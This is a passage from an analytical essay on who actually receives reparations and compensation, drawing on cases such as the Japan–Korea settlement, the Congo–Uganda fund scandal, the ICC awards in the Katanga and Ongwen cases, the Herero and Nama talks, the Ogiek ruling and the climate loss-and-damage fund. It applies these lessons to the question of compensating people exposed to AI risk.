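South Korean officials had made the individual victims part of their case. Negotiating records that Seoul released in 2005 show it asked for $364 million for about 1.03 million conscripted workers and soldiers, at $200 for each survivor, $1,650 for each death and $2,000 for each injured person. When Japan raised the possibility of paying individuals, the South Koreans said they would handle that domestically.

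President Park Chung-hee's government put most of the money into industry. About $120 million of the grants and loans went to the steelworks at Pohang, now POSCO, and other funds helped build a dam and the motorway from Seoul to Busan. From 1975 to 1977 the government paid 300,000 won, then about $620, for each of 8,552 people who had died. This totalled roughly $5.3 million, less than 2% of the grants. Forced labourers who had come home alive, including those with injuries, received nothing in that round. Under a 2007 law, more than 40 years after the settlement, Seoul began paying up to 20 million won for each person who had died or come home disabled.

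The steelworks probably did more for South Korea than $300 million in cheques would have done, which makes it good development policy. But the people who benefited most from the money were largely not those whose suffering had justified it. A miner's widow who was already old in 1970 lost her share to the steelworks and saw little of the growth.

#### What a settlement releases

A payer who settles usually wants a release, which is a promise not to bring the claim again. When a state signs one for its nationals, it may have one of three effects. The state may give up only its own right to bring the claim, which leaves each person free to sue. It may also bar its nationals from suing, so that they are still owed the money but no court will order anyone to pay it. Or it may extinguish their right to the money altogether.

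South Korea's judges disagreed about whether the country's 1965 agreement with Japan stopped victims of forced labour from suing. In 2018 the Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to pay four former forced labourers 100 million won (nearly $90,000) each. The majority held that the agreement did not cover damages for mental suffering caused by forced labour under unlawful colonial rule, because Japan had never accepted in the talks that its rule was unlawful. Three other justices thought the agreement did cover such claims, but that Seoul had waived only diplomatic protection, meaning its own right to pursue the claims on the men's behalf. Two dissented, holding that the agreement prevented the men from suing.

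Japan's government insisted that the 1965 agreement had settled the matter, and relations with South Korea worsened. Its position was awkward because in 1991 a senior Japanese foreign ministry official, Yanai Shunji, had told parliament that the agreement waived diplomatic protection but did not extinguish individual claims as a matter of domestic law. In 2023 Seoul announced that a Korean foundation would pay the winning plaintiffs out of donations from Korean companies, and POSCO gave 4 billion won. Some plaintiffs refused the money at first because they wanted the Japanese firms that had used them to pay.

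The terms of a release would matter even more for AI, because the worst harm has not happened yet. Suppose that in 2028 American developers pay Azerbaijan $500 million for endangering its ten million people, or $50 each. If the release covers only the risk up to 2028, the girl can still claim for more dangerous systems built later, and for any injury. If it covers every claim arising from AI, as the United States' settlement with the Marshall Islands covered every claim arising from its nuclear tests, then her government has sold her right to sue over a future disaster for $50, which it may never pass on to her. A treaty could prevent this by allowing governments to give up only claims for past exposure to risk.

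### How Congo won money for its war victims

The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the ICJ in 1999, while Ugandan troops were on its territory. The court ruled in 2005 that Uganda owed reparation. The two countries could not agree on a sum, so in February 2022 the court awarded $325 million, payable in five yearly instalments of $65 million (UN News, 2022). Of this, $225 million was for damage to persons, including deaths, rape, the recruitment of child soldiers and the displacement of civilians. Another $40 million was for damage to property, and $60 million was for natural resources such as looted gold and timber.

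Uganda had wronged Congo directly by invading, so Congo did not need diplomatic protection in the strict sense. The money still went to the state. The court's president said that the sums awarded for damage to people and property reflected the harm to individuals and communities. Congo had promised the judges that a fund would distribute the money fairly, supervised by bodies that included victims' representatives. The court recorded the promise in its judgment but gave victims no way to enforce it.

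The fund, known by its French initials FRIVAO, began work in 2023. So far it has focused mostly on Kisangani, a city in the north-east where the Ugandan and Rwandan armies fought each other from 5 to 10 June 2000. The fighting killed more than 700 civilians, according to a UN report cited by the news site allAfrica. The award, however, covered a much wider war that lasted until 2003.

### Where Uganda's money went

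Uganda paid Congo the first three instalments, $195 million in all, between 2022 and 2024. The fourth, due in September 2025, would have brought the total to $260 million, but in May 2026 Congo's justice minister, Guillaume Ngefa, still put the amount received at $195 million.

The ministry of justice takes about 23% of each instalment before the fund receives the rest, according to Justice Info's *Is collective compensation being used for embezzlement?*. The ministry keeps 5% for management and 18% for damage to natural resources. The 18% has some basis, since the $60 million for natural resources is about 18% of the award. But the ministry gave most of what it says it spent from this money to the state electricity company for Kisangani's power network, which is hard to count as compensation for damage to natural resources.

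Justice Info's *Should the Victims' Fund be dissolved?* describes an investigation that CREFDL, a Congolese research group, published in September 2025. CREFDL reviewed bank statements and payment lists and conducted about 50 interviews. It found that officials had spread Uganda's money over at least ten bank accounts, seven of them held by the minister of justice. It could not trace a cash withdrawal of $1.5 million, and it reported that $4.2 million had financed a currency exchange business. By October 2024, less than 2% of the $105 million allocated to individuals had reached them. These findings come from a private investigation rather than a court, and CREFDL wanted the government to dissolve the fund.

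#### Did $28 million reach the victims?

In early May 2026, Ngefa told the Senate that only $28 million of the $195 million had gone to victims. Accounts differ on whom he meant by victims. allAfrica reported that he said the money reached the real beneficiaries. Justice Info's *FRIVAO at heart of a new multi-million-dollar scandal* reports that it went to victims "whether genuine, fraudulent, or fictitious", and that some of them had to pay kickbacks to get it.

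The second version fits the other figures better. The fund had paid $2,000 each to a little over 14,000 people, which comes to about $28 million. So the figure looks like the total paid to everyone on the list, and real victims probably kept less. Even the full $28 million is only 14% of the instalments Uganda had paid, and 21% of the part that was for harm to persons, about $135 million.

The list of victims is disputed. By August 2024 the fund had received more than $105 million and certified about 3,200 victims, but had paid only 106 of them. The justice minister at the time, Constant Mutamba, then replaced its managers, and within eight months it had paid more than 14,000 people. Ngefa thinks the increase is a sign of fake victims, and a prosecutor has ordered an inquiry. CREFDL's investigation suggests a partly innocent explanation. It reports that 14,000 people had been identified as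 victims in Kisangani but that the fund had found only 3,163 of them eligible. Many of the later payments may therefore have gone to people who were already known but had not passed the checks, though that would not show that they were all genuine victims.

Both ways of running the fund hurt real victims. Slow certification left nearly all of them unpaid in the first year. Fast payment put everyone under suspicion, so the government stopped all payments. In January 2026, a spokesman for people still waiting said that more than 200 victims had died without receiving anything, according to allAfrica's *Des victimes non indemnisées réclament la reprise des activités du FRIVAO*.

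#### Cheques or power stations

Mutamba had also raised individual payments to $2,000, from a previous range of $250 to $1,000. Several people close to the fund told Justice Info that politicians did this to keep victims from looking closely at the much larger sums going to collective projects. Blaise Monduka, a lawyer who works with victims in Kisangani, alleges that ministers can make millions in kickbacks from contracts for such projects. Christian Kambi, who leads a civic group there, says that victims began asking about the collective money only when their own payments stopped.

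Some of the money did produce something. Justice Info's reporter visited Kisangani and traced the main payments:

| Recipient | Amount | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Congo Energy, to supply Kisangani with electricity | About $15 million | Work stopped, and the money is reportedly in a frozen account |
| State electricity company | $9 million | It says it has spent $2 million; only $141,000 is traceable |
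| Nature conservation institute, for the city's zoo | $4 million | Some enclosures, a transformer and a standpipe, with building still under way |
| Catholic Church | $2.5 million | Meant for church and school buildings damaged in the fighting |
| Owners of two bombed hotels | $2.5 million | A victims' leader says nobody assessed the damage |
| Rural roads office | $1.7 million | Neither the fund nor the victims can find a repaired road |
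| Memorial to the Six-Day War | $710,595 | 87% complete in August 2025 |

Victims' groups are proud of the memorial, one of the cheapest of these projects, but the expensive ones have done least for them. Charly Yenga, a nurse who spent at least eight days in an operating theatre during the fighting, still works in a Kisangani hospital that has power cuts. A university clinic spent its $100,000 on a generator, which broke down almost immediately.

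This does not prove that individual payments are always better. CREFDL calculated that each approved victim could have received up to $30,000 when the list had about 3,200 people. With 14,000 people, the same $105 million would come to $7,500 each. People in Kisangani also need electricity, and no victim could fund a power station from an individual share. The weakness of the collective projects was that hardly anyone outside the ministry was monitoring them. The decree that set up FRIVAO provided for an oversight committee, but it never functioned. The vice-president of one victims' association says that its members attended ceremonies where officials handed over the cheques and heard nothing afterwards.

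Ngefa plans to restart the collective payments first and resume individual ones only after an audit of the list. When he met victims in Kisangani in April 2026, some objected that the money was theirs by right. He told them it came from the state, which has to protect the whole population, according to allAfrica's *Le Gouvernement promet la reprise de l'indemnisation de victimes*. He was right under the classic rule, although the money had come from Uganda and most of the award was for harm to people like them.

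### The trials

Congo's highest criminal court has convicted Mutamba twice. On 2 September 2025 it sentenced him to three years' forced labour for embezzling money intended for a prison in Kisangani and ordered him to repay $19 million, according to Journal de Kinshasa's *Nouveau rebondissement au procès FRIVAO* (2026). That money was also linked to FRIVAO.

The second case began in April 2026 with Chançard Bolukola, whom Mutamba had chosen to run the fund. Prosecutors concentrated on the contracts, alleging, for example, that FRIVAO had paid $1.6 million for a six-minute documentary. The film company's head said that the original price was $640,000 and that he had already refunded the rest, which he called a mistake. The zoo's $4 million was about five times the conservation institute's own estimate of the damage. Bolukola said he had acted on the minister's orders.

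On 18 September 2026 the court sentenced Mutamba to ten years' forced labour and Bolukola to seven. According to allAfrica's *L'ex-ministre de la Justice Constant Mutamba condamné à dix ans* (2026), the court found that Mutamba had embezzled more than $20 million, including $14 million for Congo Energy and the $4 million for the zoo. The judges concluded that he had planned this from the start. He sidelined the fund's managers, appointed his 27-year-old secretary to head it, and made a close associate treasurer, a post that did not exist in the fund's structure.

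Mutamba boycotted most of the trial, and his lawyers reject the verdict. One of them, Emiphe Munganga, called the case a political and judicial plot, complained that the court had heard no witnesses, and said all the money was still in the bank. He may be right about the Congo Energy payment, since a former colleague of Bolukola also told Justice Info that it was in a frozen account. But a frozen payment does not help victims, and the court's main finding was that the money should never have gone to the company.

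Together, the two convictions concern about $39 million, a fifth of the $195 million Uganda had paid. The total loss could be larger, because the judges did not examine every payment, or smaller, if the fund recovers some of the money. The rest was not necessarily stolen. Some of it paid for real work, some is unspent and some is unaccounted for.

In November 2026 the chair of FRIVAO's board, Dismas Kitenge, announced $30 million for each of four north-eastern provinces. allAfrica (2026) reports that the fund will release the money once communities present concrete projects, and that it plans modern hospitals in three cities. The board still had to examine an independent auditor's report on the list, which now has 14,800 names.

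The four grants add up to $120 million, more than four times what individuals have received. Equal sums for each province look like a political compromise, since the war is unlikely to have done the same damage in all four. Asking communities to propose projects should help, but they need a way to check what happens after the ceremony. The assembly of Tshopo, the province around Kisangani, approved a list of priority projects in June, according to allAfrica's *L'assemblée provinciale valide les projets communautaires financés par le FRIVAO* (2026). FRIVAO had earlier given the assembly $200,000, although the assembly did not exist during the war.

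### Why victims may still need a state

Even so, the victims in Kisangani would probably have received nothing without their government. Only states can bring a case at the ICJ, so a widow who lost her house to a Ugandan shell could not have sued Uganda there herself. She could in theory have sued the Ugandan army in Uganda's courts, but the shelling may have destroyed some of the papers she needed to prove her claim.

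States also have more to bargain with. A government can offer recognition, trade or a vote at the United Nations, and it can make trouble if the other side refuses to pay. But bargaining power is uneven. Congo asked for more than $11 billion and was awarded about 3% of that. Azerbaijan alone could not put much pressure on the United States or American AI companies, and would do better to negotiate alongside other countries. A government may also use its leverage to get things it wants for itself, as South Korea did with its steelworks, or exclude injured communities from negotiations, as Herero and Nama leaders say Namibia did in its talks with Germany.

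The strongest practical argument for state claims is that they require only one negotiation. AI developers could agree terms with fewer than 200 governments, but if they had to do so separately with eight billion people, nobody would ever be paid. A state can also win when its citizens could not prove their individual losses. The ICJ did not have good enough evidence to calculate what each Congolese victim had lost, so it set an overall sum.

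These advantages all concern making the claim, and a government can make a claim without owning it or receiving the money. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, for instance, governments gathered their nationals' claims and submitted them to the UN Compensation Commission. An AI treaty could also borrow the consent rule from the 1997 nuclear protocol. Azerbaijan's diplomats would then negotiate for the girl with her guardian's permission. The claim would remain hers, and the diplomats could not settle it in exchange for a steelworks.

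## What happens when a community is paid?

A developer could also pay the girl's village, or a larger community she belongs to, without going through her government. One reason to do this is that people suffer some losses together. Kenya's government evicted the Ogiek, a people who hunt and gather honey, from the Mau Forest, which they shared. Giving each household money would not have restored their access to the forest.

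A second reason is that a payment can be too small to help once many people share it. In April 2026 the International Criminal Court (ICC) ordered €7.2 million in reparations for victims of Al Hassan, who ran the Islamic police during the occupation of Timbuktu in 2012. The case has more than 65,000 recognised victims, so equal shares would be about €111 each. According to MyJoyOnline's *ICC awards $8.4 million in compensation to victims of al-Qaeda-linked leader*, the judges preferred training, education and psychological support to cash.

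Proving each loss costs money. Suppose an AI accident costs each of 10,000 villagers $100, and checking each claim takes $60 of a clerk's time. The checks would use up $600,000 of a $1 million award. Spending the award on a school instead would avoid most of that expense, unless the payer then had to check which children were entitled to attend.

### Bogoro and northern Uganda

The ICC has tried both assessing victims individually and making a single award for a very large group. In 2014 it convicted Germain Katanga over a 2003 militia attack on Bogoro, a village in eastern Congo. Its judges assessed 341 applications for reparations individually and accepted 297. They put the victims' total harm at $3,752,700, or about $12,600 each, and held Katanga liable for $1 million of it, according to Coalition for the ICC's *Katanga*. He had no money, so the Trust Fund for Victims paid instead. The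 court's member states set up the fund and provide most of its money through donations.

Each victim received $250 in cash. *ICC awards $250 each to Congo war crimes victims* reported that survivors dismissed the sum as meaningless. The presiding judge conceded that it did not make up for the crimes. A further $919,462 went to what the court called collective reparations.

Those reparations were fairly individual in practice. According to the ICC (2017), the judges relied in particular on what victims said they wanted. The Trust Fund for Victims therefore gave most victims personal budgets, such as $3,450 for someone who had lost a home and livestock and $1,200 for someone who had lost relatives and minor possessions. Victims could spend the budget on housing, school costs or equipment for a small business, and could change their minds later. The fund supplied 253 people with goods for trades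 such as baking, tailoring and milling grain. Its staff also travelled to Uganda, Europe and the United States to give cash to victims there, who could not use these programmes.

Most of the recipients seem to have valued the result. In an evaluation that University of Edinburgh researchers carried out for the fund, about 81% of the target population answered "rather yes" when asked whether the process had led to reparation. But the programme took from 2017 to 2023 to deliver less than $1 million to 297 people. War, Ebola and Covid-19 explain some of the delay. The ICC's *Decision on the conclusion of the reparations proceedings* (2025) noted that none of the reports had examined how efficient the administration was.

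The court could not have repeated this for the victims of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group. It convicted him of 61 crimes, including attacks on four camps for displaced people and the abduction of children and women. In February 2024 it estimated that he had 49,772 victims and set his liability at €52,429,000, though he had no money either.

The ICC's *Summary of the Reparations Order of 28 February 2024* explains why the judges made the award collective. They understood why people wanted individual reparations, but thought that assessing the harm to each of so many victims would take too much time and money for what it could achieve. They considered a collective programme quicker and more practical.

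Even so, most of this collective award is cash for individuals. The ICC's *Questions and Answers on the Reparations order in the Ongwen case* (2024) lists €37,329,000 for payments of €750 to every eligible victim, €15 million for rehabilitation, and €100,000 for ceremonies, monuments and the like. The cash is 71% of the total, compared with about 7% in Katanga's case. The judges call the €750 symbolic, and the ICC's appeal judges agreed that a collective award can include money for individuals without that money counting as compensation.

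Because the award was labelled collective, the court did not have to measure how much each person had suffered. It still has to establish that each was a victim of Ongwen's crimes rather than of the wider war. The judges wanted this finished within two years, by the end of February 2026. In April 2026, more than 19,500 people had completed application forms, but officials had fully verified only about 500 (Okino, 2026, *ICC confirms sh226 billion for LRA victims in northern Uganda*).

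The Trust Fund for Victims has also run an assistance programme in northern Uganda, open to victims of the wider conflict. By its own count, the Fund gave more than 86,000 people direct help, such as surgery, counselling and support for small businesses, between 2008 and October 2025. The comparison with the Ongwen award is rough, because the programme had more time and different aims, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to link each person to a particular wrongdoer's crimes. A scheme for AI risk would not need that link. Everyone in the girl's village is exposed, so a list of residents might be enough.

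#### What Ongwen's victims have received

The appeal judges confirmed the order on 7 April 2025, according to JURIST's *ICC victim fund welcomes EUR52.4M reparation for Uganda war crimes victims*. They rejected the defence's objection that some people could also collect compensation through Ugandan courts, reasoning that the two kinds of award are distinct.

Paying for the award has been harder. In December 2025 the board of the Trust Fund for Victims said it would shortly announce its first contribution and start the programme "even if only modestly". The Observer's *Spain gives Shs 1.4bn to ICC Victims' Trust Fund* (2026) reported in late November 2026 that money for the Ugandan award was still difficult to raise. The fund hopes to collect at least €10 million a year for all its programmes. At that rate, the award to Ongwen's victims alone would take more than five years of its income.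 The fund's executive director, Ruiz Verduzco, writes in *Justice that repairs* (2026) that it has raised just over €60 million since its creation in 2002.

The judges had warned that victims might never be paid. They told the fund to put the €750 payments before rehabilitation, and to start with vulnerable people in urgent need. That is sensible when money is short, but the counselling and medical care, which were the best reasons for a collective award, then come last.

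Katanga's victims received more, and years earlier, mainly because there were so few of them. Donors could cover a $1 million award. AI developers are much richer than Ongwen, so a fund for AI risk should not depend on donations if it can make developers pay. But it would also have far more people to compensate.

A court can also recognise a community as a victim without paying the community itself. At an ICC hearing in September 2026 on crimes in Darfur, the victims' lawyer welcomed a proposal to recognise the Fur people as victims while identifying the beneficiaries separately, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. Under that proposal, the court could acknowledge what the Fur lost together without giving money to anyone who claimed to lead them. The lawyer also opposed a single model of compensation because victims disagreed about whether they wanted individual payments.

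### Who is a member?

Dividing a community's money equally gives its members a reason to keep others out. American law has dealt with this for decades, because the United States has paid many tribes for land it took or bought too cheaply. The Indian Tribal Judgment Funds Use or Distribution Act of 1973 requires the Secretary of the Interior to prepare a plan for each award after consulting the tribe and holding a hearing. At least 20% of the money must go to common needs such as education, unless the Secretary decides that the tribe's circumstances clearly justify an exception. Members can share the rest, and the plan must protect children's shares.

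Suppose a tribe with 1,000 members wins $10 million, keeps $2 million for a school and divides the rest equally. Each member gets $8,000. If the tribe first removes 200 people from its roll, the remaining 800 get $10,000 each, a gain of $2,000. Without the school reserve, the same expulsions would raise each share from $10,000 to $12,500, a gain of $2,500. That $500 difference is unlikely to stop anyone who is tempted to expel members. Spending the whole award on the school would remove most of the temptation, but members with urgent bills would get no cash.

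People whom a tribe expels often cannot appeal to anyone outside it. In Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. The Court held that Julia Martinez and her daughter could not challenge the rule in federal court under the Indian Civil Rights Act. Tribes value this control over membership as part of their self-government, and the federal government has a poor record of deciding who counts as an Indian. But this control can let the people who gain from an expulsion make the final decision about whether it was fair.

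#### Does money cause expulsions?

In an early case involving a payment much like a judgment fund, the Cherokee Nation's council divided $300,000 from its western lands only among Cherokees by blood in 1883. It excluded the freedmen (people whom Cherokees had enslaved, and their descendants), although an 1866 treaty had given them the rights of citizens. Congress later appropriated $75,000 for the freedmen and two other groups the council had excluded.

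Casinos have since created larger and more regular payments. In 2004 and 2006, the Pechanga Band in southern California expelled more than 200 people, when each adult member was receiving well over $100,000 a year from its casino. An anthropologist the band had hired concluded that the ancestor of one expelled family had belonged to Pechanga. The band's leaders said that they were enforcing the membership rules and that money had nothing to do with the expulsions.

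In *Dismembered* (2017), David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins count roughly 80 Native nations that have expelled or banished members, for motives including family feuds, racial prejudice and fights for control of tribal government. Many tribes pay dividends without expelling anyone. In 2007 Cherokee voters removed about 2,800 descendants of freedmen from citizenship, even though the Cherokee Nation does not pay casino dividends to its citizens. A federal court ruled in the descendants' favour ten years later. Payments per head are therefore probably one of several causes of expulsion, and most dangerous where people already want to exclude a rival family.

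A payer can weaken a council's incentive to remove members by keeping its own list of recipients. When Congress distributed more than $100 million to the Western Shoshone under a 2004 law, it paid living people with at least one-quarter Western Shoshone ancestry, whether or not a tribe had enrolled them, so no council could increase its members' shares by removing names. But many Western Shoshone had wanted their land back rather than the money, and an ancestry requirement imposed by Congress is not an attractive model for an AI fund.

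Another option is to promise each eligible person a fixed sum, as in the Ongwen case, so that nobody's share grows when a neighbour is turned away. But villagers may help each other make false claims, since someone outside the community pays for them. Okino reports that an ICC official warned Ugandans against this, and that the Trust Fund is setting up victims' committees to watch for it. If the money starts to run out, however, committee members will again be competing with the people whose claims they check.

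### Who speaks for the Herero and Nama?

Between 1904 and 1908, German colonial troops in what is now Namibia killed tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people, by many estimates most of the Herero and about half of the Nama. In May 2021, negotiators for Germany and Namibia initialled a joint declaration in which Germany acknowledged that the killings were genocide from today's perspective and promised €1.1 billion over 30 years. Of this, €1.05 billion was for development projects in seven regions where many descendants live, and €50 million was for reconciliation and remembrance. Germany avoided the word "reparations" and denied any legal duty to pay.

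The Ovaherero Traditional Authority and the Nama Traditional Leaders Association rejected the declaration. They objected that two governments had negotiated over a crime against their ancestors without letting them choose their own representatives. In 2006 Namibia's National Assembly had passed a motion backing Herero demands for reparations. The motion treated the government as an interested party in talks between its nationals and Germany. In 2021 the government itself was negotiating with Germany, and the communities were at best its advisers.

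The Namibian government replied that an elected government acts for all its citizens. It also pointed out that it had consulted chiefs and that some Herero and Nama leaders had taken part. Both arguments have some merit. Germany could hardly have signed a treaty with every royal house, and the two bodies that objected did not represent every descendant. After the Herero paramount chief Vekuii Rukoro died in June 2021, rival claimants disputed who should succeed him.

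But winning elections gives the government a weaker claim to speak for the Herero and Nama than to set a tax or build a road. The Herero and Nama are a small minority of Namibians, and the governing party draws much of its support from the north, whose people were not the main targets of the genocide. Even if every Herero and Nama voter opposed the declaration, other voters could keep the government in office. The government also cannot claim to be the elected representative of Herero whose ancestors fled to Botswana and who are citizens there.

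Who negotiated determined who would benefit. One of the seven regions contains the capital, Windhoek, where people of every background live. Roads and clinics there would help many Namibians who have no connection to the genocide, but nothing in the plan would reach Herero in Botswana. The declaration also states that the money settles all financial aspects of the matter between the two governments. The objectors feared that Germany would use that sentence against any later claim they made.

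Page and Nuti observe in *The Ethics of Reparations Policies* that claimants often suspect governments of using reparations to strengthen their own authority, especially when nobody asks the victims what form the reparations should take. They also ask whether the people who organise a campaign may claim for the whole group, since other members may oppose it, not care, or never have heard of it. It would therefore have been better to let the communities choose delegates and then vote on the text, since replacing the ministers with the chiefs who objected would not have been enough.

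In January 2023 the two traditional bodies and an opposition politician asked Namibia's High Court to set the declaration aside. In February, UN human rights experts published their criticism of both governments for leaving out the communities' freely chosen representatives. The governments kept negotiating but still had no final agreement when Namibia held its first national genocide remembrance day on 28 May 2025.

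If developers offered money for the girl's language community, the ministry in Baku could make the same argument as Namibia, and the speakers would need the same chance to vote on the text.

### Who makes Kenya pay?

The Ogiek won a court ruling as a people. Kenya had evicted them from the Mau Forest several times, saying it needed to protect the forest. Kenya does not let individuals or private groups sue it directly at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, so the African Commission, a separate human rights body, brought the case. In 2017 the court held that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to land, culture and development, among others. It also found no good evidence that the Ogiek were responsible for the destruction of the forest.

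In June 2022 the court awarded the Ogiek 57.85 million Kenyan shillings for material losses and 100 million for moral harm, about $1.3 million in all. The Commission had asked for around $297 million. The court set an amount it considered fair because it lacked reliable evidence of the Ogiek's losses. About 15,000 Ogiek lived in the Mau Forest, so an equal division would have given each roughly $90.

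The court instead ordered Kenya to put the money into a community development fund within a year. A committee that included representatives chosen by the Ogiek would run the fund. Kenya also had two years to mark out the Ogiek's ancestral land and grant them collective title to it. The land was worth far more to most of them than $90, and they could only own it together.

The order avoided the mistakes of the German–Namibian talks, but it left the fund under the control of the government that had done the wrong. Kenya had already set up a task force after the 2017 judgment and never published its report. It then missed the June 2023 deadline for the fund and the June 2024 deadline for the land titles. In November 2023 the authorities evicted about 700 people from the Sasimwani area of the forest and destroyed their homes. The African Court has no police or bailiffs to enforce its orders.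 It can report a disobedient state to the African Union, but the Union's members are other governments, which are reluctant to punish a fellow member.

A community claiming from an AI company would have one advantage over the Ogiek, because courts can seize a company's money more easily than a government's forest if the company has assets in a country whose courts are willing to act. But the community's own government could still obstruct the payment by refusing to register the village's fund, freezing its bank account, or demanding that the money pass through the treasury. Developers could reduce this risk by paying into an account abroad before they deploy a dangerous system. The villagers would then not have to pursue the company for payment, though they might still have trouble getting the money into their own country.

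### Which communities could take the money?

Only some of the groups that might claim for AI risk have both a settled membership and a recognised way to make decisions.

| Group | Who belongs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Federally recognised American tribe | People on an official roll, though the roll may be disputed | Usually an elected council |
| Village or town | Registered residents, often without recent migrants | A local council, if it has real authority |
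| Trade union | Members who pay dues | Elected officers, with ballots on major agreements |
| Established church | Baptised or registered members | Often clergy whom the members did not elect |
| Occupation | No clear boundary | Nobody |
| Language community | No clear boundary | Usually nobody |

It is fairly easy to determine who belongs to the girl's village, since her neighbours know who lives there. It is harder to determine who can make decisions for it. Azerbaijani villages elect municipal councils, but government-appointed officials hold most of the power over local affairs. A payment to the council might therefore end up under the control of the government the payer was trying to avoid.

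Occupations are poorly suited to community payment, even though AI may harm them as groups. No list defines who is a translator. The group could include a woman who lives on legal translation, a student who subtitles films at weekends, and a man who gave up the work last year because software had become cheaper. Some occupations have a union that comes close to representing them. In December 2023, American film and television actors approved a contract that included rules for AI copies of performers, with 78% of votes in favor. But only about 38% of eligible members voted, and actors outside the union had no say. Actors in most other countries have no union that could negotiate such a deal.

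A language community has the strongest case for a shared payment, but often there is nobody to receive it on the community's behalf. Khinalug, for example, is the language of one mountain village in Azerbaijan. The village council could perhaps run a school for the language, but families who have moved to the lowlands also speak it and have no vote in the village.

A scattered community can, given time, create a list of voters and a body that can sign agreements for it. The Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, have done this by electing their own parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland. In Norway, people can join the electoral roll if they regard themselves as Sámi and either spoke Sámi at home or had a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who did. People still disagree about who qualifies. In 2015 Finland's highest administrative court ordered the country's Sámi Parliament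 to add 93 people it had rejected. Four years later the UN Human Rights Committee found that Finland's courts had violated Sámi rights by overriding the parliament's decisions. These disputes were about the right to vote, and paying each member would have made them worse.

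## Whom does loss-and-damage finance pay?

Climate change resembles AI risk more than a war or an eviction does, because it endangers billions of people who did little to cause it. A farmer in Malawi has no more say over foreign power stations than the girl in Azerbaijan has over foreign AI laboratories. The countries that pay also refuse to call the money compensation, and AI developers would probably want to do the same.

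Governments use the term loss and damage for climate harm that people cannot or do not avoid by cutting emissions or adapting. For example, if families adapt by putting their houses on stilts but the sea takes the village anyway, the lost village counts as loss and damage. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because loss-and-damage money is mostly paid after harm occurs, and almost everyone emits some carbon, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI. But governments have spent years arguing over who should receive the money, and an AI fund would raise many of the same arguments.

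### What the Paris exclusion changes

Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement recognises loss and damage. Rich countries, above all the United States, accepted the article only with a safeguard in the decision that adopted the agreement, which states that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance, reports that governments used similar wording when they agreed to create a loss-and-damage fund in 2022, and again a year later when they settled its rules.

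As a result, countries can apply to the fund for money but can't enforce a debt against it. Developing countries have requested about $2.8 billion, and the fund has made $342 million available, or 12% of that. If the requests were debts, the fund could pay each country 12 cents on the dollar and would still owe the rest. Because they are requests for grants, it can pay for some projects in full and refuse the others without owing anything for them. A campaign group quoted in Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) estimates that the money will cover about 22 of the 176 requests.

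Donors also decide how much money the fund can distribute. Developing countries argued that polluters should pay and wanted the fund to be able to commit at least $100 billion a year. Developed countries rejected any such figure and insisted that contributions were voluntary.

The wording does have advantages for recipients. Nobody has to prove that emissions caused a particular flood, and unlike South Korea in 1965, a country that accepts a grant gives up no claims in return. When Nauru, Tuvalu and several other Pacific states joined the Paris Agreement, they declared that they were keeping whatever rights to compensation they had under other law. An AI fund with similar wording might start paying before anyone agreed who was at fault, but the girl would have no grounds for complaint if it paid nothing for her.

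### What "country-led" means

The World Bank hosts the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage (FRLD), and developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on its board. Developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change may apply, but the rules do not define that phrase. Developed countries wanted to concentrate the money on small islands and the least developed countries. Others pointed to Pakistan, which belongs to neither group but had floods that affected 33 million people in 2022. The compromise for the start-up phase, recorded in FRLD's *Decisions of the Board* (2025), lets all particularly vulnerable developing countries apply but reserves at least half the money for small islands and the least developed countries.

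The same decision calls for "bottom-up, country-led and country-owned approaches". In practice, each government names a national authority or contact, and every request must come from that office or carry its written endorsement. The government also signs the legal agreement and leads the evaluations. Villages cannot apply, so a project can be country-led even if the people whose homes flooded had little part in designing it.

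The Fund's governing rules allow money to travel by several routes, which FRLD's *Background paper on access modalities* (2024) lists.

| Route | Who receives the money first | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget support | The national treasury | Approved in principle in 2025, but not working as of March 2026 |
| Accredited bodies | Ministries, development banks, UN agencies and some charities that other climate funds have already vetted | The main route in the start-up phase |
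| Small grants | Communities, indigenous peoples and vulnerable groups | The secretariat proposed leaving these for a later phase |
| Rapid payment | Mainly governments, after a disaster | No permanent procedure |

Budget support has stalled partly because the World Bank normally lets only international bodies draw money directly from such funds. The hosting agreement also bars the Fund's staff from making funding decisions, so outside consultants review the applications.

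The second route often relies on regional or international bodies. FRLD's *Proposal for the start-up phase of the Fund* (2025) counted 155 accredited bodies, including 84 national ones from only 53 developing countries. Governments of other developing countries need a regional or international partner until budget support works. Even countries with their own accredited bodies often use foreign ones. At the older and larger Green Climate Fund, national and regional bodies made up 63% of those accredited, but international bodies ran a disproportionate share of the projects.

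### Who has been paid so far?

The loss and damage fund had not paid anyone when the UN climate conference COP31 opened in Antalya in November 2026. It had $822 million in pledges, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026), but Climate Funds Update put the amount paid in at about $445 million in February.

The start-up phase offers grants of between $5 million and $20 million. The board first gave it $250 million, then raised this to $342 million in July 2026 after 119 countries had applied (FRLD 2026). Projects in Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti were ready for a decision at the July meeting, but the board postponed them until December to compare them with the other applications, almost 100 of which had arrived on the last day. AFP says that the board has promised to award $92 million in December, but it may have confused this with the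 increase in the start-up phase's funding, which was also $92 million.

Nepal got a faster answer but has not yet received any money. After floods in late August 2026 killed at least 1,000 people and left more than 5,000 missing, its government asked the board for a special decision. In October the board provisionally set aside $20 million, plus $1.6 million (8%) in oversight fees, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. The grant would cover less than 1% of the estimated $2.56 billion in damage. Nepal still has to submit a formal application, which the board will consider in December, more than three months after the floods.

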